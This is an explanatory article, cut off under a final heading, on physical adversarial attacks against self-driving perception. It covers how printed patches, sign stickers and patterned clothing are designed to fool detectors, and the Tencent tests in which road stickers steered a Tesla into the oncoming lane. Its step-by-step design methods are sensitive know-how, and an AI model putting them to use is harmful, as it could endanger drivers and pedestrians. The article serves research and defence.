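# Physical adversarial attacks on autonomous driving: road stickers, altered signs and patterned clothing

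## How a car's software reads the road, and how an object can mislead it

A physical adversarial attack on a driving system uses something placed in the world, such as a sticker, an altered sign or a patterned shirt, to make the car's software misread what its camera records, without the attacker touching the car. The idea comes from laboratory work on image recognition in the early 2010s and reached driving in 2017, when one paper concluded that such attacks posed little threat to object detection in autonomous vehicles. Two papers presented working attacks in 2018. By early 2022, *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, had collected 53 papers on attacking or defending the AI parts of driving systems. By then researchers had led a Tesla into the oncoming lane with stickers on the road and hidden people from detection software with printed clothing. How much these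 attacks endanger people in or near a car depends on how the driving system uses camera images to control the car.

### From the camera to the steering wheel

Conventional driving software divides the work among separate programs. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes four stages: sensors record the surroundings, a processing stage cleans and aligns the recordings, machine-learning models interpret them, and the system exports a list of objects with their positions, speeds and labels. The planning and control programs work from that list and don't need the image.

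*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how automated lane centring, the driver-assistance function that steers to keep a car in the middle of its lane, usually processes a frame from the forward camera. The software first crops the frame to the road surface. A lane-detection network then outputs points along the left and right lane lines, and a curve-fitting step turns the points into two smooth curves. Many of these networks also use information from earlier frames, since lane lines barely change from one frame to the next. A planning step then sets a desired path, typically midway between the curves, and a controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. The last step turns the steering towards that angle, up to a maximum rate.

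In the system that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering could change by at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. Even if one misread frame made the software command a 90-degree turn, the steering would move only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, and the car would shift by about 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles an hour. An attack on lane detection therefore has to succeed on frame after frame, while the car's movement keeps changing the camera's view of the pattern.

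An object detector works on the same camera images. It draws a box around each object it finds, gives the box a class, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score, and discards boxes that score below a set threshold. A tracker then links each object's boxes across successive frames and estimates its position and speed, so the car does not lose track of a cyclist whom the detector misses for a moment. The software next predicts where each object is heading. The planner uses the prediction to decide whether to cruise, stop or change lanes, and the controller converts that decision into throttle, braking and steering.

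Cars differ in how much they depend on cameras. Gupta and Passerone list 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) for Tesla's current hardware, compared with 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars for Waymo's robotaxis. Extra sensors let the system check what the cameras detect, but how well this works also depends on how the system combines the sensor data. If it merges raw data or features early, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the combined data before the system has checked it.

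They also differ in how far they divide the work. A single "end-to-end" network takes in images and outputs a path or driving commands. Tesla presented version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software in November 2026 as an upgrade to every part of its "end-to-end driving network", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). That is a change from 2022, when Shen and colleagues wrote that industry used such networks only for demonstrations, because separate modules are easier to debug and to surround with fixed safety rules. Some research systems fall between the two designs, with a network that outputs waypoints, a series of positions the car should pass through, and an ordinary controller that follows them. An attacker tries to corrupt a lane curve or a box in a modular system, and the path itself in an end-to-end network.

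### Who is driving

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into six levels. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes them by who drives. At Level 1, the system provides continuous help with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the human remains fully responsible and must watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask the human to take over. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) cites the shift of liability to the manufacturer at Level 3 as one reason carmakers have preferred to extend Level 2.

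SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level of automation to the feature in use, not to the car. The distinction is needed because the same model of car can operate at different levels. Full Self-Driving in customers' Teslas is Level 2, and the driver is responsible at all times (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service in Austin that includes the ordinary Model Y (Teslarati, *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*, 2026). Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it steps in only for a moment.

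The level of automation determines whether a person is there to correct the error an attack causes before the car crashes. Sato and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the car left its lane in under 2.5 seconds, their figure for an average driver's reaction time to a hazard. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to make that correction, so it has to rely on its other sensors and its planning rules.

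### What makes an object adversarial

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) define an adversarial example as an ordinary input with a small but deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their experiments, they changed the numbers in an image file. A physical adversarial example is a real object or marking that has the same effect when a camera captures it. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), a study of clothing patterns, describes the attacker as modifying the object rather than the digital image. Physical changes are small in a looser sense. A sticker on a sign may be plainly visible to a passer-by, but it covers a limited area. It is adversarial because someone chose its pattern for its effect on a model.

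An adversarial pattern leaves the camera's picture sharp but causes the software to misread it. Covering the lens with tape is different because it removes information and leaves the system with no usable picture. Gupta and Passerone likewise treat rain, fog, poor light and objects in the way as conditions that can strengthen or mask an attack, not as attacks. Shen and colleagues include a borderline case, a translucent film with coloured spots that an attacker sticks onto the lens.

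A physical attack differs from hacking in the usual sense because the car's software still runs as its engineers wrote it. An intruder who alters that software, the car's internal messages or its models' training data needs access to them, and only 6 of the 54 attacks that Shen and colleagues tallied worked that way.

Adversarial examples and ordinary mistakes can be hard to tell apart. A shadow or a patch of tar can mislead a lane detector by accident, and the car may respond just as it would to an attack. But an attacker can search through many candidate patterns for one that the model gets badly wrong, and changes chosen this way turn out to mislead the model far more than accidental ones.

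### Why many small changes add up

To see the size of that gap, suppose a simple program decides whether a square of 50 by 50 pixels contains a lane line. It multiplies the brightness of each of the 2,500 pixels by that pixel's fixed weight, which can be positive or negative, and adds up the products. If the total is above zero, it reports a lane line.

Now let an attacker change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 100. That is little more than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, and no human would notice it. The attacker brightens each pixel that has a positive weight and darkens each pixel that has a negative one, so that every change pushes the total upwards. If the weights average 0.01 in size, each pixel adds about 0.005, and together they add

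2,500 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 12.5.

The square's score rises from −10, a firm "no lane line", to +2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues give a general formula in which changing each of *n* inputs by ε, with weights of average size *m*, moves the score by ε*mn*. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels in the image, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.25, a fiftieth as much as with a designed pattern. This is why a model can cope well with dirt and camera noise and still fail on a designed pattern. The toy model may also help explain why distance matters to a physical attack, because the same sticker fills a quarter as many pixels from twice as far away.

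Goodfellow and colleagues tried the calculation on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its full range in the direction that increased the model's error. This change was far larger than the one in the toy example, but people could still read the digits.

Driving systems use deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and their quick method of attack, which relies on that assumption, worked on deep networks. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this explanation. It traced how a network's output changes between an ordinary image and its adversarial version, and found more departures from a straight line in that direction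 than in a random one. The linear account predicts the opposite. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews a rival view, that networks learn features that predict the right label in the training images but that a slight change can spoil. The arithmetic therefore shows how small changes can accumulate, but it is probably not the whole reason they do so in the networks that cars use.

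### What the attacker knows, and what the attack changes

The attacker in the toy example had to know the model's weights to choose the direction of each change. An attack designed with access to the target model's internals is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see those internals. Attackers usually get around this by designing the pattern on a surrogate, a different model that they can inspect, and relying on transfer, meaning that the pattern also works on the target.

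Adversarial examples designed on one network often fool another, but less reliably. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the examples they had designed on it, and 40.9% of those they had designed on a second network, which they had trained to resist such attacks. Researchers working on autonomous driving have tried to narrow this gap. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, designs each patch against several detectors together and reports better transfer than earlier methods.

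About two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box. In the rest, the attacker could not see the model's internals but had some other information, such as its confidence scores. The white-box assumption can be realistic. Sato and colleagues point out that an attacker can buy or rent the same car and reverse-engineer it, as researchers at the Chinese company Tencent did with Tesla's Autopilot, and that some lane-centring software is open source. Still, a white-box success rate is weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a car whose software the attacker has never seen.

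Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) named the two main forms of attack on object detectors in *Seeing isn't Believing*. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected by pushing the confidence of its box or the probability of its class below the threshold. An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. A car may drive past a hidden stop sign, or brake for a phantom obstacle and block the traffic behind it. Some attacks fit neither category. The software can still detect a speed-limit sign but report the wrong number, and a lane detector outputs a curve instead of a box, so an attacker has to change the curve's shape.

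### Three kinds of test

The errors described so far are in a model's output, and they may not make the car do anything wrong. Researchers can test an attack's effects in three ways. They can run the model alone on images and score its output, run the full driving system in a simulator, where each steering or braking command changes what the camera records next, or use a real car.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), shows that a patch can change a network's output without much changing how the car drives. The researchers placed adversarial patches in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested three publicly available research systems. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three, but those designed to steer it off course did not. In two of the systems, the patch shifted the direction of the network's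 waypoints but hardly changed the steering command, so a test of the network alone would have counted the attack as a success. One of these systems had a rule that compared the waypoints with the next GPS target on the route and overrode them if they strayed too far. The car left its lane only when the researchers switched off such rules. The other system kept turning correctly even without its rules, probably because of the way its controller worked.

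Simulators have limitations too. In the same experiment, CARLA's lighting bleached the colours of the patches, so the researchers turned off the lighting effects on them, which can't be done on a real road.

A test with a printed pattern may still cover only a vision model rather than a whole car. Zhao and colleagues put their patterns in front of a real camera, indoors and outdoors, at distances of up to 25 metres, but the success rates they report are for object detectors. The term "real car" can also mislead. In the real-vehicle experiment of Sato and colleagues, the researchers fed the car a recorded trace of the attack instead of having it drive over a printed patch. Results from a trial on a production car apply only to that car model and the software version it was running, which the maker may since have replaced.

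Testing the model alone takes far fewer resources than testing a full driving system, and most studies do only that. Only a quarter of the work that Shen and colleagues surveyed included any test of a full system, simulated or real. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, the share was 7.4%, while for research on attacking drones it was 100%. Success rates in this field therefore usually measure how often an attack changed a model's output, and even a high rate may not indicate where the car would have gone.

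## How a pattern is designed to work after it is printed and filmed

The attacker in the toy example could set the brightness of every pixel in an image file, but someone who prints a pattern controls only the ink. The printer, the lighting and the camera all alter the pixel values that reach the model, and those values keep changing as the car moves. Many patterns that fool a model as image files fail once they are printed and filmed, so researchers now simulate both steps while they design the pattern.

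### What printing and filming do to a pattern

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran the first test of this kind in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They altered photographs to make Inception v3, a network that names the main object in a picture, misclassify them. They then printed the altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. They made some images with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is quick, and others with a method that refined the pattern over many small steps. When given the original files, the network correctly classified only 1% of the refined images and 36.3% of the one-step images. When given the photographs, it correctly classified 60% of the refined images and 36.4% of the one-step images. The refined patterns probably relied on exact pixel values, which the printer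 and camera did not reproduce.

The team also applied distortions one at a time by computer and measured a "destruction rate", the share of working adversarial images that are classified correctly after the distortion. Changes in brightness or contrast destroyed less than 20% of the examples from any method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of those from the multi-step methods. A brightness change shifts neighbouring pixel values by the same amount and preserves the differences between them, whereas blur averages those differences away.

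Distance acts like blur because the camera records the pattern with fewer pixels. For *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), which judged the threat to autonomous vehicles to be small, Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed small printed stop signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran the object detector YOLO on the photos. For a multi-step attack, the destruction rate (the share of attacks that no longer worked once photographed) rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. At the longer distance, the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made almost no difference, but the detector also missed most of the ordinary signs.

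A pattern can lose much of its detail when it is filmed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) studied two-metre decals on vehicles seen from the air. Each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a decal digitally designed at 256 dots wide was only about 36 pixels wide in the image.

Colour is another source of error. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, designed patches for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and tested them on two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 when the team pasted the patches into the images, but only to 0.90 when they printed them on a machine costing about $35,000. The digital and printed patches differed in 99.34% of their pixels, though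 that count includes differences too small to matter. Even in photos of an unchanging scene taken 30 seconds apart, 78% of pixel values changed. The team used the default settings of a standard toolkit, so patches designed to allow for printing might have lost less of their effect.

Cameras also differ in how they process what the sensor records. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work in which these differences strongly affected whether a patch kept working.

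Including these distortions in the design can recover much of the effect. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated Kurakin and colleagues' experiment with patterns that changed each pixel by between 2 and 16 of 255 brightness levels. Patterns designed only as files stopped working once printed. When the researchers instead adjusted each pattern based on the network's response to the printed version, the network often got every photo wrong, although the same patterns did poorly as files.

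### Designing for the average view

Lu and colleagues had asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did so with a method they named expectation over transformation. A conventional attack searches for the pattern that works best on one image, while theirs searches for the best average result over a chosen range of simulated conditions. In symbols, it looks for the altered image *x*′ that maximises

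E[log P(*y* | *t*(*x*′))] − λ · E[*d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))].

Here *t* is a randomly drawn transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or lighting, and E is the average over all such draws. P is the probability the model gives to *y*, the wrong class the attacker wants. The subtracted term penalizes the visible difference *d* between the altered image and the original, *x*, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

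To hide an object, an attacker minimises the average detection score instead. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever the score reaches 0.5, and two patterns leave these scores from three viewpoints:

| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean | Views that hide the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1 of 3 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3 of 3 |

An attacker who tested only view 1 would choose A. But B has the lower average score and hides the person in all three views, even though none of its scores is as low as A's lowest.

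A low average score does not guarantee that the detector will miss the person in every view. A pattern C with scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95 would have a mean of 0.35, lower than B's, yet the detector would find the person in view 3. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only the part of each score above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, only C has a loss above zero, so B ranks better.

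Athalye and colleagues first tested their method on 1,000 digital images, each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, size, position, brightness and noise. On average, the model assigned the attacker's chosen class in 96.4% of cases. They then added camera noise and printing errors to the simulation and 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial colouring. In 100 photos of each object from many viewpoints, the model classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. It classified ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time.

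Making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, which helps explain why physical patterns are so much more visible than digital ones. The pattern is also not guaranteed to work outside the range that the designer simulated.

### The design loop

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used this approach to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 behind a printed card about 40 centimetres square. Their program started with random pixels and repeated five steps:

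1. Place the current pattern in a batch of training images, over each person.
2. Transform each copy at random. Thys and colleagues rotated and resized it, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise.
3. Run the detector on the images, leaving the detector itself unchanged.
4. Measure the loss, a single number that is low when the attack works. Theirs used the highest score that the detector gave to any object.
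5. Adjust the pattern. Calculating backwards through the detector and the transformations gives the gradient, which indicates for each pixel of the pattern whether a brighter or darker value would lower the loss, and by how much. The program then changes all the pixels slightly in that direction.

The gradient takes the place of the fixed weights in the toy example. Because the images and transformations vary from one pass to the next, the loop tends to favor changes that help in many views over changes that help in only one. The same loop can serve other aims with a different loss. In an attack on lane detection, for instance, the loss measures the shape of the lane curve.

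When the pattern was pasted digitally into test images, the detector found 26.5% of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it still found 87.1%, so most of the effect came from the design rather than from covering part of the body. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding the printed card and reported that it generally worked well, but they gave no success rate.

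### Printable colours, smoothness and disguise

Left to itself, the loop may produce colours that no printer can reproduce, or fine speckle that a camera cannot resolve. Designers therefore add penalties to the loss. A typical hiding attack searches for the pattern that minimises

E[*S*] + α·*N* + β·*V* + γ·*D*,

where *S* is the detector's score after a random transformation, *N*, *V* and *D* are penalties, and α, β and γ set their weights.

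*N* is the non-printability score, which researchers first used in a 2016 attack on face recognition with printed spectacle frames. In Thys and colleagues' version, the program measures how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, then adds up these distances. Athalye and colleagues instead varied the colours at random during the design, so that the pattern would tolerate printing errors.

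*V*, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. A pixel with value *p* contributes √((*p* − *q*)² + (*p* − *r*)²), where *q* and *r* are the values of the pixels below it and to its right. A block of uniform colour scores zero and a fine chequerboard scores high. The penalty pushes the design towards larger patches of colour, which are more likely to remain visible from a distance.

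*D* is the difference between the pattern and a harmless image that the designer wants it to resemble. In the simulation study *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used such a term to make a pattern look like a flower to people while a detector identified it as a stop sign. The term is meant to keep people from becoming suspicious and does not help the attack on the model. Not every harmless image the team tried produced a pattern that worked well.

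These penalties restrict the search, but the restriction on colour did not consistently weaken the attack when Shrestha and colleagues tested it. Earlier studies had mostly used a standard list of printable colours, but they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their own printer could produce. Restricting the design to those colours raised the success rate on three of six segmentation models (networks that label every pixel) and lowered it on some other models. A printer's limited colours therefore seem to be poor protection. Their test with printed decals found no measurable effect, but it was too small to show whether the attack had survived printing, because it could rule out only success rates above 13.3% and the simulation had predicted 12.1%.

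### A patch for any scene

Athalye and colleagues designed the colouring of one object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) extended the average to cover the background as well. They pasted a patch into many different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and trained it to make image classifiers classify the images as a toaster. The resulting patch is universal, meaning that its designer doesn't need to know the scene in which it will be placed. One person could therefore design a patch and share the file for others to print.

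In one demonstration, a classifier labeled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In digital tests on randomly chosen photographs, the patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. It also kept much of its strength when disguised with a tie-dye pattern.

Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier must choose one label for a whole photograph. The classifier therefore learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the model than any real object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still detect everything else. That seriously limits an attack on driving software, which must find many objects in the same image. To hide an object from a detector, the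 attacker needs a different loss.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known early experiment on road signs, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their loss included the non-printability score and an average over many views. They doubted that computed transformations could capture every physical effect, so they also used real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. A mask confined the pattern to the sign, and in some tests to areas shaped like graffiti or a few black and white stickers.

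The team attacked two classifiers they had trained on American and German road signs. In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. An attack counted as successful if the classifier labelled the ordinary sign correctly from that position but gave the altered one the attacker's chosen label. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, approached at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame.

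Black and white stickers on a stop sign made the classifier for American signs label it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. Graffiti-shaped stickers succeeded from 10 of the 15 positions. A printed poster covering the whole sign succeeded in every stationary and drive-by image. Stickers designed for the other classifier made it label the sign "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of drive-by frames.

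In a further test, on a right-turn sign, the success rate depended on what counted as success. The classifier mislabeled the altered sign from every position, but it called it a stop sign, as the attacker intended, from 73.3% of them. The abstract of the paper's first version reported a 100% success rate because either of two wrong labels counted as a success. Schneier (2017) reproduced that abstract in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*.

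The car in the experiment was not self-driving, despite Schneier's title. It only carried the phone, and the researchers cropped each sign out of the image by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less exactly, the stickers produced the chosen label less often, about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. A driving system has to detect a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) based the conclusion in its title on data that Eykholt's team had shared.

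A detector is harder to mislead because it looks for signs of any size anywhere in the image. YOLO v2 divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to keep its score below the threshold in all 1,805 boxes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) found that their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. So they changed the loss to the highest stop-sign probability in any box, and moved and rotated the sign at random while designing the pattern. They also added the total-variation term because speckled patterns had worked poorly from a distance.

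The team filmed the new signs from 30 feet away until they left the camera's view, and ran the detectors on the video. These are the shares of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

| Attack | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

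The rates include any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign. The 30-foot distance is also short, since a car travelling at 20 miles an hour covers it in about a second. The attack failed in poor light, at sharp angles and at greater distances, because these conditions removed the detail the patterns depended on. Still, the results showed that a printed pattern could hide a sign from a standard detector in most frames of an outdoor video, which Lu and colleagues had not managed a year earlier.

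Eykholt and colleagues also used stickers to make YOLO v2 detect nonexistent stop signs on a wall and a cupboard. The attack succeeded in 25 to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

### Designing without the model's gradients

All of these loops need the gradient, which only a white-box attacker can calculate exactly. Other attackers can estimate it by querying the model, or submitting inputs and recording the outputs. Testing each pixel of a 50-by-50 pattern separately would take 2,500 queries for a single adjustment. Attackers can instead change many pixels at random, see whether the score rises or falls, and combine many such trials into an estimate of the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a widely used software library, describes tools for this estimation and for averaging over transformations.

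*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service without knowing its design or training data. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presented a patch attack that uses only a detector's output scores and a fixed number of queries. Such methods suit online services better than cars. A car does not normally show its driver the detector's scores, so an attacker would have to extract them from the hardware or use much less detailed output, such as a symbol on the dashboard.

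The other way is to run the whole loop on a surrogate, either a public model that does the same job or one the attacker trains to imitate the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used trained surrogates against models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to train the surrogate, its adversarial examples succeeded in 96.19% and 88.94% of cases, respectively. The surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler technique, could stand in for nearly every type of classifier it studied. These attacks used digital inputs, whereas a printed pattern has to survive printing and filming as well as the change of model.

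### Why transfer is uncertain

Transfer varied widely in the stop-sign videos. Eykholt and colleagues designed their patterns on YOLO v2 and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Indoors the poster worked equally well on both, but outdoors the stickers' success rate fell from 63.5% on YOLO v2 to 18.9% on Faster R-CNN. The comparison probably overstates how well the attack transfers, because Faster R-CNN reported only objects that scored at least 80%, so a modest drop in confidence was enough to hide the sign.

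Thys and colleagues likewise found that their patches transferred poorly from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN. When they trained a patch to lower the score for "person", it came to resemble a teddy bear, another class that YOLOv2 was trained to detect. A model that wasn't trained to recognise teddy bears may respond differently to the patch, which could explain the poor transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), by contrast, reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions on two image datasets. Newer design methods may explain some of the difference, as may the choice of images and success criterion.

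The largest comparison comes from outside driving. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 programs that detect faked images, using each in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other 59. Attacks transferred better between models that shared an underlying network or training data, though which of these mattered more depended on the attack. If this also holds for road scenes, a low success rate with one surrogate is weak evidence that a model is safe, because another surrogate may match it more closely.

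Attackers usually train transferable patches on low-resolution photographs of pedestrians. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) notes that these patches usually perform poorly in high-resolution driving scenes.

Designers try to improve transfer by keeping the pattern from depending on one model's peculiarities. For example, the multi-detector method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* keeps adjusting the weight of each detector's loss so that the detector with the largest loss does not dominate the design. Smoothness may also help. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which smooth patterns transferred better between models than finely detailed ones.

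Some apparent transfer has nothing to do with the pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared every decal with a control of the same size and found that simply having an object on the vehicle caused most of the raw success against detectors. After they subtracted the control's effect, no detector showed a gain of more than 2.6 percentage points. A transfer rate reported without such a control may therefore be poor evidence of how well the design transfers.

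## The Tesla test in which road stickers led the car into the oncoming lane

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers could try their patterns on the car they meant to attack, so they did not have to rely on patterns transferring from another model. Autopilot was Tesla's Level 2 driver-assistance system, and its Autosteer mode steered the car along the detected lane. The team tried to start the wipers of a dry car, to make the software miss a real lane line, and to make it detect a line that was not there, but only the false line changed where the car drove.

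### Inside the lane-detection software

The researchers had already found a way to gain root access, or full control, of the Autopilot computer. They used it to reverse-engineer the software, replace camera images with their own and read the networks' outputs. They still had to treat the networks as black boxes because they could not calculate gradients. Tesla had converted the calculations to 8-bit integers to save time and had compiled some custom layers.

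The researchers were surprised to find that one large network handled most of the perception, with lane detection among its many outputs. Ordinary code then traced lines through the lane output, filtered out probable false detections and determined each line's type. The results went into a virtual map of the car's surroundings, which the controller used to choose steering commands. Some of the map code checked for implausible values. The team did not analyse the controller, reasoning that anyone who could mislead the sensors could change the car's path without knowing how the controller worked.

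### Starting the wipers on a dry windscreen

Many cars detect rain with an optical sensor on the windscreen. The Tesla instead used a wide-angle camera and a small separate network that scored each image for rain from 0 to 1. If the score passed a threshold (the team gives 0.25 as an example), the wipers could start.

Each trial image had to go to the car and back, which took at least a second. An image from the car's cameras has about 1.2 million pixels, so testing them one by one would have taken two weeks for a single adjustment. The researchers tried quicker ways of estimating the gradient and also considered training a surrogate, but both needed too much computation. They settled on particle swarm optimisation, a search method that needs only the score:

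1. Generate 50 random noise patterns and add each to the same camera image.
2. Run all 50 images through the car's network and record their rain scores.
3. Shift each pattern towards a mixture of two others: the best version of itself so far, and the best version that any of the 50 has reached.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising.

The search raised one image's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although people could hardly tell the two versions apart. When the team fed the altered image into the Autopilot computer, the wipers ran at high speed.

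To make the pattern usable in the physical world, the team confined the noise to a patch, which lowered the rain score but kept it above the threshold. They still could not reproduce the patch accurately in front of the car, so they displayed patterns on a television placed there and used the car's own rain score to guide the search. Every trial therefore included the distortions of the screen, the lens and the camera. Black and white speckle barely raised the score, probably because the camera could not resolve it. A computer-generated texture resembling water or cells had the same effect as water sprinkled on the windscreen.

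This was a working physical attack on a production car, though a minor one. The researchers suggested that a screen beside the road or on the back of a taxi could do the same, but they don't describe testing either.

### Trying to erase a lane line

The team next looked for small changes that would make the software miss a real lane line. They ruled out covering the line or blinding the camera, since either would defeat any lane detector and the team would learn nothing about this one. They first worked on recorded images, using several search methods to alter the line and the area around it. Heavy noise on the left line made it vanish from the network's output, but weaker noise barely changed the output.

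Patches around the line also worked in the recorded images, so the team placed real ones on a road. The left line disappeared from the car's central display, leaving only the right one. These were the least visible patches that had worked, but the researchers thought a driver would still find them hard to miss. They concluded that the lane recognition was robust and that an attacker would struggle to use unobtrusive markings to disable it in a moving Tesla. They did not report any effect on the steering.

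This less famous result is evidence in Tesla's favour. The team found no inconspicuous way to hide a lane line, even with the car, its software and as many trials as they had time for.

### The false line at the intersection

The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines, which would explain why making the network miss a line was so hard. They then tested whether a network so good at finding lines would also mistake other marks for them. Without using a search algorithm to design the marks, they drew three tiny squares on the road surface in a camera image, and the software detected a lane line with high confidence.

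For the road test, the researchers stuck small stickers on the ground at an intersection and let the car cross it in Autosteer mode. Lane lines usually stop at the edge of an intersection, so the software has to connect the lines behind the car with those on the far side. It treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right, and the car veered left to stay inside it. Halfway across, the software detected the real line dividing the two directions of traffic on the road ahead. Traffic there keeps to the right, so this line should have been on the car's left, but the software treated it as the right-hand line too and the car drove into the oncoming lane.

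An attack on lane centring normally has to fool the software in frame after frame. In the Tesla test, the stickers had to work only until the car crossed into the oncoming lane. From then on the software was following the road's real markings, which could keep the car there.

The white paper gives no speed, number of attempts or success rate for this test. Some of the missing figures come from a follow-up study by members of the same lab and two universities. Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Good to Be Safe*, used the same model of car and the same software version, but replaced the simple squares with markings designed by a search algorithm. The algorithm looked for the highest value of

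visibility of the false line in the software's output ÷ visibility of the marking in the camera image.

In one camera image, a thin streak 12 of 255 brightness levels lighter than the road was enough for the system to detect a clear lane line. In the road test, which used real stickers at a crossroads, the car was averaging more than 40 kilometres an hour when it swerved. It moved 5.1 metres sideways and continued in the oncoming lane, with nobody touching the controls. Jing and colleagues do not report a success rate for the drive either, so the two studies show that the attack could work on this car but not how often it would.

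### Why the software accepted it

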